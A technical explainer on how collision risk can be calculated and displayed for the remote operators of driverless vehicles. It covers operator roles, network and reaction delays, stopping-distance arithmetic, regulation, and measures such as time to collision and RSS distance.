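# Calculating and displaying collision risk for the remote monitoring of driverless vehicles

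## The remote operator's job and workstation

Remote operation is the practice of monitoring, advising or driving a road vehicle from somewhere else, usually a control room, over a wireless network. Companies that run driverless taxis, shuttles and trucks employ remote operators because the software on board still cannot handle some situations, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones or a police officer's hand signals. The operators see the road only through screens. A collision-risk display adds an estimate of how likely a vehicle is to hit something within a stated time, and in some designs how severe the impact would be. The display's content should depend on the operator's daily work, and most remote operators in 2026 do not spend the day watching for collisions.

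### Driving, assisting and monitoring

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, without a human driver, under the conditions its engineers built it for. Those conditions, which include roads, weather and speeds, are its operational design domain. One shuttle's domain might be a few mapped streets in daylight, at speeds below 30 mph.

The engineering body SAE International defines two kinds of remote work in its standard J3016. In remote assistance, a remote operator gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle when its ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, the operator performs some or all of the driving task in real time, including steering, braking and accelerating.

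*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) starts from these definitions and proposes a test for distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving. It divides the vehicle's software into three stages: sense, plan and act. If the operator's input enters at the sense or plan stage, the ADS still drives and the operator is assisting. If the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators, at the act stage, the operator is driving remotely. The test does not depend on the operator's equipment, so someone using a steering wheel and pedals may still be assisting. For example, if the software has classed a shadow as a possible obstacle, the operator might use the wheel and pedals to show that they would drive straight over it. If the vehicle uses those movements only to reclassify the shadow, this counts as assistance.

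Remote monitoring means watching data and video from a vehicle without influencing its motion. Many taxonomies list it as a third kind of remote operation, but Shi and colleagues leave it out because, they argue, people monitor effectively only when they have a defined objective, meaning something to detect, identify or react to. A collision-risk display is one way to provide that objective.

Shi and colleagues hold that someone must watch the vehicle continuously when a remote assistant's advice could take it outside its operational design domain. Inside that domain, the ADS avoids collisions by itself, so an assistant may approve a manoeuvre and look away. But if the assistant marks an area as drivable where the ADS had detected an object, the vehicle may disregard that object and leave its domain, and its collision avoidance is then no longer reliable. Monitoring the vehicle after such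 advice is one of the clearest uses for a risk display.

An intervention, in the broad sense, is any operator action that changes what a vehicle does or passes the vehicle to another operator. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) uses "remote intervention" more narrowly, for actions such as releasing a stopped vehicle, ordering a safe stop, switching off the ADS or sounding the horn, but not for steering or giving advice.

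Such mismatches are common. Shi and colleagues found that a 2024 United Nations working document uses "remote management" to cover remote driving, monitoring and assistance, while a research survey uses it for everything unrelated to driving. J3016 avoids "teleoperation" because the literature uses the word inconsistently. Companies also use their own job titles. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven companies. In their replies, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, called these staff "remote assistance specialists", and Zoox called them "TeleGuidance tacticians". Motional replied that it does not use remote assistance operators, but then described agents who approve or suggest paths for its cars. Anyone comparing studies or companies has to check what the staff could do to the vehicle.

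### Two jobs in the control room

Wolf and colleagues collected control-room tasks from about twenty earlier publications and assigned them to two roles. The fleet manager watches many or all of the vehicles for anything abnormal, handles routes, schedules and charging, prioritizes incoming requests, and passes those that concern driving to a remote operator. The remote operator deals with one vehicle at a time and has to understand its surroundings quickly from video, vehicle data and maps. When remote help fails, a field operator travels to the vehicle.

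Wolf and colleagues justify the split with an argument from Dix and others that one person cannot support a single vehicle and oversee a fleet at the same time, because understanding one traffic scene takes too much mental effort. In a small fleet, one person may hold both roles in turn, becoming a remote operator on taking over a vehicle. The framework leaves open whether a fleet manager could order a vehicle to stop, a question that matters for risk displays. Giving the order takes only a moment, but Wolf and colleagues were unsure whether someone watching a whole fleet knows enough about any one vehicle to do so. The fleet manager needs a display that picks out the right vehicle. The operator who then opens that vehicle's feed needs to know which object is dangerous, where it is and how soon it matters.

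### What is on the screens

A typical workstation combines live video, a map, a bird's-eye view, vehicle status and a message panel. Software draws the bird's-eye view using the vehicle's sensor data and map. Vehicle status includes speed, faults and connection quality. The message panel shows requests from the vehicle and the operator's replies.

Companies differ in what they let their remote staff see and do. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes live feeds from the exterior cameras, a three-dimensional graphic of what the car's software has detected, and a rewind function for checking what happened just before. Zoox's tool also shows the actions that the ADS intends to take. Motional's agents have only the exterior cameras and sensors and cannot see or hear the cabin, whereas Tesla's staff can talk with riders. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, its staff can also send commands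 to nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards, operate the door locks, reboot the system, or set a new destination.

The video may clearly show a pedestrian who is missing from the bird's-eye drawing because the software failed to detect her. If the display calculates risk from the same detections, the risk figure will not account for her either.

### One request, from vehicle to operator and back

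Wolf and colleagues drew a state diagram that covers situations step by step, such as a robotaxi arriving at road works where the cones stand in an unusual pattern.

1. The car is in unmonitored automated driving. The control room receives its position and status, and no remote operator is watching it.
2. The ADS cannot find a valid path. It carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition: a stable, stationary state that keeps the chance of a crash low. The car automatically sends a request.
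3. An operator connects and assesses the scene. If the obstruction has gone, the operator releases the car to continue. If the route is still blocked, the operator enters an alternative manoeuvre, by advice or by remote driving. If neither is possible, the operator deactivates the ADS and the fleet manager sends a field operator.
4. After a successful manoeuvre the car drives on by itself while the operator watches, until the operator ends the connection.

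Waymo's procedure is looser, and the car need not stop first. The system assigns each question, such as which lane a set of cones closes, to a free agent certified for that type of request. The agent can answer it, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. Meanwhile, the ADS keeps driving and processing sensor data. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, so agents often study a scene for a question that no longer needs an answer. When an answer arrives, the ADS checks it against current conditions. A Waymo video shows a car holding back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

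In the state diagram, an operator can also become involved without a request from the vehicle, when a fleet manager notices unexpected behaviour or inconsistent data and asks the operator to look. A fleet-wide risk display would be most useful in this case, because it could point to a vehicle that has not called for help. The companies' letters contain little about this route. The diagram draws on literature and expert meetings, and is based on the assumption that every minimal risk manoeuvre ends safely. Wolf and colleagues call for road tests to validate the diagram.

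### Situation awareness

After connecting to a vehicle, the operator must build up what researchers call situation awareness. In the 1990s, the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next.

An operator might connect to a robotaxi waiting behind a delivery van on a two-way street. At the first level, the operator notices the van, its open rear doors and a cyclist approaching from 40 metres away in the other lane. At the second level, the operator infers from the open doors that the van will stay where it is, so the robotaxi can pass only by using the cyclist's lane. At the third level, the operator works out that the cyclist, riding at five metres per second, will arrive in eight seconds, while the robotaxi would still be alongside the van. An operator can succeed at one level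 and fail at the next, so one who sees the cyclist may still approve the manoeuvre.

A driver in the car follows the scene as it develops, but a remote operator joins partway through, cannot feel the car's motion, and sees the scene a fraction of a second late. Waymo's rewind function shows the operator some of what they missed. A collision-risk estimate is a forecast, so it mainly supports the third level of situation awareness, which is anticipating what will happen next. It does not show why the vehicle has stopped, and an operator who does not know why may misjudge how to respond to the forecast.

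### Practice in 2026

At most of the commercial operators that have described their remote work, staff answer requests and do not watch every vehicle continuously. Waymo and Tesla say this explicitly. Waymo's agents return to a common pool after each request, usually within seconds. Tesla's staff watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to vehicles at will. Aurora, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility also describe staff who help with situations the vehicle cannot resolve alone. Zoox is a partial exception. It said in its reply that the TeleGuidance team monitors the fleet, but also that tacticians are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request.

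The companies also do not present their remote staff as a defence against imminent crashes. Waymo wrote that requests to its staff "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance", and Zoox that its tacticians need not respond in real time to prevent a collision. Waymo does send its staff collision alerts, which arrive in about 100 milliseconds, but these are for confirming a collision that has already happened, and the car pulls over with or without the confirmation. A display that warned operators before impact would therefore give most of them a new task.

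The details below on locations, network delay and control come from the replies. Some of the delay figures come from later correspondence reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way network delay | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No figure | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | No |
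| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | No figure | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median 150 ms (US centres), 250 ms (abroad) | Only to prompt a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph; unused outside training as of February |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms | No |

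At 30 mph, a car travels two metres during a transmission delay of 150 milliseconds and about 3.4 metres during one of 250 milliseconds. Decision latency runs from the vehicle's query, or a visible event, to the execution of the operator's response, so it also includes the time the operator needs to look, think and enter an answer. Waymo says its average time from request to delivered advice is "a matter of seconds", and a car at 30 mph travels about 13 metres each second.

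Markey's office treated the spread in network delay as a safety risk in itself. It cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. The companies answer that delay matters less when the ADS keeps driving and can reject outdated advice. That is a fair answer when the operator is advising on traffic cones, but not when a warning is useful only if the operator acts on it in time. The ADS also cannot be relied on to reject bad advice. A federal investigation cited by Markey's office found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

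Only Waymo gave a usable figure for staff numbers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. That figure dates from February, when the company served six US cities. By August it served 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), so the ratio may have changed. No company disclosed how often its staff help, so it is impossible to work out how busy they are.

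The letters contain some details that a display designer could use. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, and May Mobility's take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo screens applicants for colour blindness and tests their spatial recognition. A firm that doesn't screen for colour blindness would be unwise to signal danger by red and green alone. The job also changes as the software improves. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026.

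All of this information comes from what seven American companies chose to tell a critical senator, and practice elsewhere may differ. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the Chinese firms Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide use remote operators who can drive the vehicles. The newsletter also describes Tesla's staff in Austin as monitoring the fleet remotely and stepping in when cars get stuck, though it calls the details opaque. That description is hard to reconcile with Tesla's account of a help queue.

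## Deciding which dangers an operator can act on in time

A collision warning is useful to a remote operator only if there is still time to act on it. Designers can check this before they draw anything on a screen by comparing the distance to a danger with the distance the car needs to stop. The stopping distance has to include the road the car covers while the operator is looking, thinking and pressing a button.

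### The stopping calculation

At speed *v*, a car covers *v* × *t* metres during a delay of *t* seconds. It then needs *v*² ÷ 2*a* metres to brake to a standstill, where *a* is its deceleration. The stopping distance *d* is the sum of the two:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead. Braking at 6 m/s², the car takes 2.3 seconds and 16 metres to stop, whether on-board software or a remote operator applies the brakes. Software that reacts in 0.3 seconds adds 4 metres, so the car stops after about 20 metres, well short of the pedestrian. An operator whose total delay is 2.25 seconds adds 31 metres, so the car needs about 47 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at roughly 44 km/h.

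The same formula gives the longest delay that would still avoid the collision. Braking takes 16 of the 35 metres available, leaving 19 metres, which the car covers in 1.36 seconds. Stopping distance is much shorter at lower speeds. At 20 km/h, the operator with the 2.25-second delay stops the car in 15 metres.

### Where the 2.25 seconds go

The first delay comes from the video, which reaches the operator a fraction of a second late. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured this delay on a Kia Soul connected to a control station over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. They placed a running clock in front of the car's camera and compared it with the clock's image on the operator's monitor. The image was 202 milliseconds late on average and sometimes more than 300, with a measurement error of about 50 milliseconds. A data packet took only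 28 milliseconds to cross the network and return, so most of the delay must have come from capturing, compressing and displaying the video, which a faster network would not have sped up.

Commands travel faster because they contain little data. In the same tests, a command and its acknowledgement took 47 milliseconds, or about 23 milliseconds each way. Delays vary between networks, and *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports about 100 milliseconds from operator to vehicle and 300 milliseconds back, in tests with a one-tenth-scale vehicle on a real wireless network. The delays that robotaxi companies gave Senator Markey mostly fall in that range.

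The car then has to carry out the command. Testouri and colleagues found that the Kia's wheels could lag a steering command by up to 750 milliseconds, including network delay. They did not measure the lag in braking. They judged the whole system safe only below 20 km/h.

The table shows these measurements beside one possible breakdown of the 2.25 seconds. The times for noticing, understanding, choosing and brake response are assumptions.

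| Step | Measured | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the screen | 0.20 s on average (Testouri and colleagues) | 0.20 s |
| Operator notices the pedestrian | No separate figure | 0.50 s |
| Operator understands the danger | No separate figure | 0.80 s |
| Operator chooses and presses the brake | No separate figure | 0.50 s |
| Command reaches the car | 0.02 s (Testouri and colleagues); 0.10 s (*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*) | 0.05 s |
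| Brakes respond | No figure for brakes; up to 0.75 s for steering | 0.20 s |

The technical steps take 0.45 seconds in total. To stay within the 1.36-second limit, the operator would have to notice the danger, understand it, choose a response and press a control in 0.91 seconds. An alert could help the operator notice the danger sooner, but the other steps would remain.

The takeover time of drivers behind the wheel, measured from the automation's request to the driver's response, offers a rough comparison. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports an average of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. It also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. If a remote operator took 2.72 seconds to respond, on top of the 0.45 seconds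 of technical delay, the car would stop in 60 metres.

Drivers take longer to take back control when there is no emergency, and their times vary more. Claims Journal's *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (2017) describes an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds across studies. A system designed for the average driver would therefore give many slower drivers too little time. Researchers often measure takeover times in driving simulators, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* notes that these can differ substantially from times in real cars.

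Remote braking is hard even for people who do it regularly. In a survey of remote drivers, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), 57.9% described braking as challenging, partly because they could not feel the car slow down. One experienced driver judged where the car would stop by lining up an on-screen box with the stop line. Delay also makes continuous control worse. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) tested people steering a small mobile robot and found that their speed and accuracy first fell clearly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. That threshold may not apply to cars in road traffic.

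### Understanding a scene after connecting

The example assumes that the operator is already watching the right car. Most operators instead connect when a request arrives and have to work out the situation from scratch. In one of the few experiments to time this step, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, the psychologist Clare Mutzenich (2022) showed people 60 videos filmed in all directions from a stationary car. They were asked to imagine that a driverless vehicle had stopped and needed help, and to press one of four buttons for each video to continue, go left, go right or reverse. The obstacles included dead ends, closed gates, diversions and objects in the road. Each person saw half the videos on a monitor, turning the view with a mouse, and half in a virtual-reality headset.

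The 47 people whose data were usable took 5.81 seconds on average to decide with the monitor and chose correctly 92% of the time. With the headset, they took 4.65 seconds and chose correctly 96% of the time. Decisions took about a quarter longer in scenes with closed gates than in construction scenes, and about a fifth less time in scenes with objects in the road.

If an operator needed 5.81 seconds before braking, the car in the example would travel 103 metres before it stopped. This distance is only a guide, because Mutzenich's participants were solving a navigation problem with no crash approaching, and they might have reacted faster to a pedestrian. In other ways the task was easier than real work, because the participants had practised on eight videos, had only four answers to choose from, faced no network delay, and knew that the car would carry out their choice only once it was safe.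 Five or six seconds is a reasonable planning figure for an operator who has just opened a vehicle's feed, until someone measures response times in the real job.

A designer also needs separate time estimates for different kinds of intervention, because approving a path and stopping a car place different demands on the operator. Scholtz estimated such times for semi-autonomous vehicles in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, to help decide whether one operator could handle several vehicles.

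More information does not always shorten the time. In another of Mutzenich's experiments, people understood driving videos less well when the screen also showed a rear view. A risk display also adds information, so it could have the same effect. It might still help operators predict what will happen next, which people seem to do mainly when prompted. When Mutzenich asked viewers to describe what was happening in driving videos, hazards to watch for made up only 1% of the things they mentioned, compared with 19% when she asked what would happen next.

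### Dangers that leave seconds

A pedestrian stepping out, a car running a red light and a vehicle braking hard ahead all leave a few seconds at most to react, so the on-board software has to deal with them. An operator who happens to be watching may also press the brake, but nobody should count on it.

On-board braking also has limits, because the software that controls it can fail. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2021 crash in which a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that the car crashed within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving system shutting down because of a rounding error. An operator with a 2.25-second delay would have had at most a quarter of a second to brake, enough to slow the car by about 5 km/h. A second on-board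 braking system that keeps working when the main software stops protects against this kind of failure.

A risk display can still help before a danger enters this category. If it shows that a car is approaching a crowded crossing with a poor view, the operator may be able to ask for a lower speed or another route. During remote driving, it can also show the distance at which the operator's own braking would come too late. *How direct control enables safer teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* (Rosenzweig, 2021) describes such a display from Ottopia, where Rosenzweig is chief executive. It marks two distances ahead of the car. The vehicle will brake by itself at the nearer one, and the operator should start braking at the farther one, which allows for video delay and reaction time.

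In the worked example, those distances would be about 20 and 47 metres. A pedestrian 35 metres away is between the two, so only the car can still prevent the collision. Rosenzweig gives no test results. A line based on an average reaction time would be too close to the car for an operator who reacts more slowly.

### Dangers that leave tens of seconds

A robotaxi stopped in a live traffic lane endangers whoever comes up behind it. A car approaching at 50 km/h from 300 metres away will arrive in about 22 seconds. If the operator needs 6.3 seconds, including the technical delay, the robotaxi has about 15 seconds to pull over. That may be enough if the automated driving system can still move the robotaxi. The display should cover the road well behind the vehicle because rear-end collisions are common. The Assembly's paper cites a study in which they made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes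 reported in California from 2018 to 2022.

In the other common case, a vehicle is waiting for approval of a doubtful manoeuvre, and the approval can quickly go out of date. When the robotaxi is waiting behind a delivery van, a cyclist is eight seconds away in the lane it needs to use. An operator who connects at that moment and takes 5.81 seconds to decide sends an answer when the cyclist is only about two seconds away and the gap is no longer usable. A display could count down the time until the gap closes and mark an answer as too late to use. Waiting usually does little harm, since the robotaxi is already stationary, whereas a wrong approval could cause a collision.

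The time an operator has to act sometimes depends on how the company has programmed the car. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. No operator could have acted in time to prevent the first impact. If the car had stayed stopped, an operator would have had time to look at the video before it moved again. A risk display could help the operator decide whether to let the car move by showing that an object had disappeared from view close to it.

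### Dangers that leave minutes

The control room has minutes to respond to flooding ahead, a fire scene or a failure of the traffic lights across a district. Operators can reroute vehicles, hold them at the kerb or send field staff. A collision probability calculated from the car's sensor data helps them little, because the car may not detect the water or the fire hoses until it arrives. A map showing the closed area and the vehicles heading towards it would help more.

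Cars can easily wait minutes for help when many need it at once. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo's vehicles stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. In those conditions, operators would mainly struggle to decide which stopped car to help first. A risk display could rank a car blocking a fire engine, or standing in fast traffic, above one parked safely at the kerb.

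### Letting software limit or override the operator

Engineers can design the vehicle to reject dangerous commands rather than rely on the operator to react faster. In this arrangement, called shared control, the software checks the operator's steering and speed commands and carries them out only if it assesses them as safe, according to the *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022). In some designs, the software continuously calculates the risk of the operator's steering and takes more control as the risk rises.

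In *Risk-Aware Shared Control for Teleoperation of Automated Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, Brecht and Diermeyer (2024) added moving road users to this kind of system. They built two proof-of-concept versions. One uses time to collision, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and course. The other considers road users who might emerge from places hidden from the vehicle's sensors, such as the space behind a parked van. They report that both versions reduced the risk and criticality of situations with moving objects. Lower calculated risk is encouraging, but it does not show that real operators would have fewer collisions in traffic.

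*Steering Action-aware Adaptive Cruise Control* (2022) leaves the steering to the operator and lets the software control only the speed. The software samples many paths the operator might steer next, picks the riskiest, and sets a speed from which the car could still stop on that path. In tests with a one-tenth-scale vehicle, this kept the vehicle safe even when the operator's commands would have caused a collision. The operator can steer freely, but the car also slows down for dangers the operator may not have intended to approach.

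In *Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay Compensated Safety Filtering*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined a warning for the remote driver with a filter on board the vehicle. The warning uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that puts a margin of error around a forecast, sized to contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. The filter corrects for the age of the operator's command and for outside disturbances, then solves a small optimization problem to find a command close to the operator's that meets a mathematical safety condition. Zhang and colleagues tested the system in a driving simulator, where they could control the delay.

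The time budget is a reason to let the vehicle override the operator, because a check on the vehicle doesn't have to wait for the video or the operator's reaction. But the operator is often involved because the vehicle's software has misunderstood the scene. If it mistakes a plastic bag for a rock, it will also block a harmless command to drive on. In the Ottopia system, the vehicle keeps control of the brake even after stopping, for as long as it detects an obstacle close by, so a false detection could leave it stuck. Letting operators overrule the block would free the vehicle, but would also remove the protection when the operator is wrong.

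The display has to show when the software has intervened and which object caused it to. Otherwise an operator who presses the accelerator and sees no movement may blame the network and press harder. Ottopia's nearer line serves this purpose by showing the operator in advance where the car will brake.

### What the law requires of the human

Germany's law gives the task to a technical supervisor, who must be human and may work from a control centre. *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?* (Schwindt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) derives the supervisor's tasks from the bill that parliament passed in 2021. When a vehicle cannot continue within its rules, for example because it would have to break a traffic law to get round an obstacle, the supervisor checks the manoeuvres it proposes and approves one. The supervisor can also deactivate the automated driving function, which brings the vehicle to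 a minimal risk condition, and must then arrange safety measures such as hazard lights.

Schwindt and colleagues state that remote supervisors do not monitor each vehicle continuously. A supervisor has to notice a fault message or request, then gather enough information to decide what to do. Most of these decisions concern waiting vehicles, and the supervisor has tens of seconds to make them. The tasks they describe do not include watching a collision-risk display. As design advice, they recommend sorting fault messages by urgency and adding a sound to the most urgent.

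The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates journeys with a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who may have to take over, from journeys without one. It provides for licensed operators for journeys without a user-in-charge and leaves the detailed licensing conditions to regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027. Any duty to provide particular control-room screens would have to come from those regulations or the conditions of a licence. BSI Flex 1887, a guide to human factors in remote operation from the national standards body BSI, is voluntary, so it cannot by itself oblige a company to install a display.

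California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has newer and more detailed rules. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their adoption on 28 April, with some provisions taking effect later. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department took its definitions of remote assistant and remote driver from SAE's J3016 after companies objected to its earlier wording. Under the adopted definition, a remote assistant may alert the automated driving system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, and a risk display could prompt the assistant to do so.

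According to the Assembly's paper, both remote assistants and remote drivers must be able to immobilize the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, staffed by people with situation awareness of the vehicle. When emergency officials close off an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. A car at 30 mph travels a mile in that time. Neither time limit is meant for immediate hazards, such as a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

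The California DMV's adopted text also requires a company seeking a permit for driverless vehicles to describe its remote operations in its safety case, the structured argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe. The description must cover response times, the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and the remote assistant, and the tests showing that the system copes with that delay. It must also list the data that assistants receive, such as camera feeds and vehicle speed, and explain how these data support situation awareness. The safety-case definition sets no maximum delay and does not require a collision-risk display. A company that gave its assistants such a display would presumably have to describe it in the safety case and explain how it helps them.

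## Measuring closeness to a collision from distance and speed

The simplest measures that a collision-risk display can show are based on positions and speeds, which a driverless vehicle already estimates many times a second. Traffic researchers devised most of these measures from the late 1960s onwards to study near misses, because crashes are too rare to study easily. They call them surrogate safety measures, while engineers of automated vehicles call them criticality metrics. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) reviews 43 of them. Five of the best known are enough to show how such measures work and where they fail.

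### Five measures and one example

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) is following 24 metres behind another travelling at 12 m/s. In the formulas below, *g* is the bumper-to-bumper gap, *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind and *v*₂ is the speed of the car in front.

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed, *g* ÷ (*v*₁ − *v*₂), where *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind and *v*₂ is the speed of the car ahead. If the gap is 24 metres and the car behind gains 8 metres every second, the TTC is 3 seconds at their present speeds. If the car behind is not gaining, the two never meet at those speeds and the TTC is infinite.

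Time headway is *g* ÷ *v*₁, the time the car behind needs to reach the spot where the car in front is now. In the example it is 1.2 seconds. Headway indicates how much time the car behind would have to react if the car in front braked. It cannot show whether a collision is coming, because it does not include the speed of the car in front. According to Westhofen and colleagues, several countries use headway in their advice to drivers and as a threshold for fines.

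Required deceleration is the gentlest constant braking that would avoid a collision, equal to (*v*₁ − *v*₂)² ÷ 2*g*. In the example it is 64 ÷ 48, or 1.33 m/s², which is mild. The formula assumes that braking starts at once and that the car in front holds its speed. If the car in front is already slowing at 2 m/s², the required deceleration rises to 3.33 m/s². Delay also raises it. Even if the car in front holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 8 metres each second. After the 2.25 seconds that a remote operator needed in the earlier pedestrian example, only 6 metres are left and the car has to brake at 5.3 m/s².

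Post-encroachment time (PET) applies to road users whose paths cross. It is the time between the first leaving the crossing point and the second arriving there. If a cyclist clears the point at 4.0 seconds and a car reaches it at 5.5 seconds, the PET is 1.5 seconds. PET is not useful when one car is following another.

The fifth measure is the minimum safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. The rules aim to guarantee that a car never causes a collision, although somebody else may still run into it, as *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) explains. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced RSS, makes the car behind responsible for keeping a distance large enough that it will not hit the car in front whatever that car does. The formula is:

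*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *v*₂² ÷ 2*B*

The car behind has a response time *ρ*, during which it might accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car in front might brake as hard as *B*. The calculation includes acceleration because RSS allows the car behind to do anything during its response time, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) identifies full acceleration as the worst case.

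With a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of 2 m/s², the car behind covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car in front, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 9 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 9, or about 56 metres, more than twice the actual gap.

| Measure | What the software must know | Value in the example | When it is available |
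|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Gap and both speeds | 3 s | Live |
| Time headway | Gap and speed of the car behind | 1.2 s | Live |
| Required deceleration | Gap and both speeds | 1.33 m/s² | Live |
| PET | When one road user left the crossing point and the other arrived | None | Only afterwards |
| RSS distance | Both speeds and four assumptions about response, acceleration and braking | 56 m | Live |

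Software can calculate a real-time version of PET by forecasting when each road user will reach the crossing point and taking the difference. *PRISA* (2026), a study of roadside sensors at junctions, calls this predicted post-encroachment time. Its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

Some figures based on TTC, such as its lowest value or the total time it spent below 3 seconds, can also only be calculated after an encounter is over, so they suit incident reviews better than live displays.

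### Equal speeds and a short gap

Now suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s and are 6 metres apart. The closing speed is zero, so the TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. Yet if the car in front slows at a gentle 2 m/s², the gap closes in 2.4 seconds unless the car behind slows as well. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and software in the car behind brakes equally hard half a second later, they still collide, at a closing speed of 4 m/s.

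TTC gives almost no warning of this crash. It drops from infinity to 1.25 seconds within half a second of the car in front braking hard, which leaves too little time for the remote operator to do anything. Headway and RSS both indicated the danger before the braking began, because the headway was only 0.3 seconds and RSS requires a gap of 40 metres at these speeds.

Headway has the opposite fault, because it doesn't account for the speed of the car ahead. When a faster car cuts in 6 metres ahead, the headway is as short as it would be behind a slower car at that distance, even though the gap is growing. A display that uses either measure needs to show the other beside it.

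TTC also fluctuates more when the two vehicles' speeds are nearly equal. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction at junctions with traffic lights, warns that small errors in position can substantially change TTC, PET and required deceleration. Suppose the software calculates closing speed from two measurements of the gap taken a tenth of a second apart. A 10-centimetre error in one of them would shift the closing speed by 1 m/s. For a car 6 metres behind another and gaining at 1 m/s, the calculated TTC could be 3 seconds or infinite, when the true value is 6 seconds. Real systems smooth their measurements over more frames, which makes TTC steadier but slower to respond to changes.

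### Junctions, turns and pedestrians

TTC works less well when paths cross. A robotaxi travelling at 10 m/s is 30 metres from the point where its path crosses a cyclist's. The cyclist, riding at 5 m/s, is 10 metres from that point and will reach it a second earlier. If the software treats each of them as a moving dot, the dots never touch and the TTC is infinite. Westhofen and colleagues point out that this happens in many junction scenes, because the model predicts a collision only if two road users will be in the same place at the same moment.

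Giving the road users their real size helps only partly. With a car 4.8 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and a bicycle 1.8 metres long and 0.6 metres wide, the cyclist clears the car's path about 0.4 seconds before the car arrives. The pass is uncomfortably close, but the time to collision (TTC) is still infinite. If the cyclist slows to 4 m/s, the TTC drops to 2.7 seconds.

Predicted post-encroachment time works better because it gives the size of the miss. Another option is to calculate when the two road users will be closest and how far apart they will then be. At their original speeds, the robotaxi and the cyclist will be closest in 2.8 seconds, with 4.5 metres between their centres. *Proactive Risk Navigation System for Real-World Urban Intersections* (Puphal, Flade and colleagues, 2023) describes a display for drivers built on this principle at the Honda Research Institute. The software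 ignores encounters in which the road users will stay more than a set distance apart, and rates the rest by how soon they will happen.

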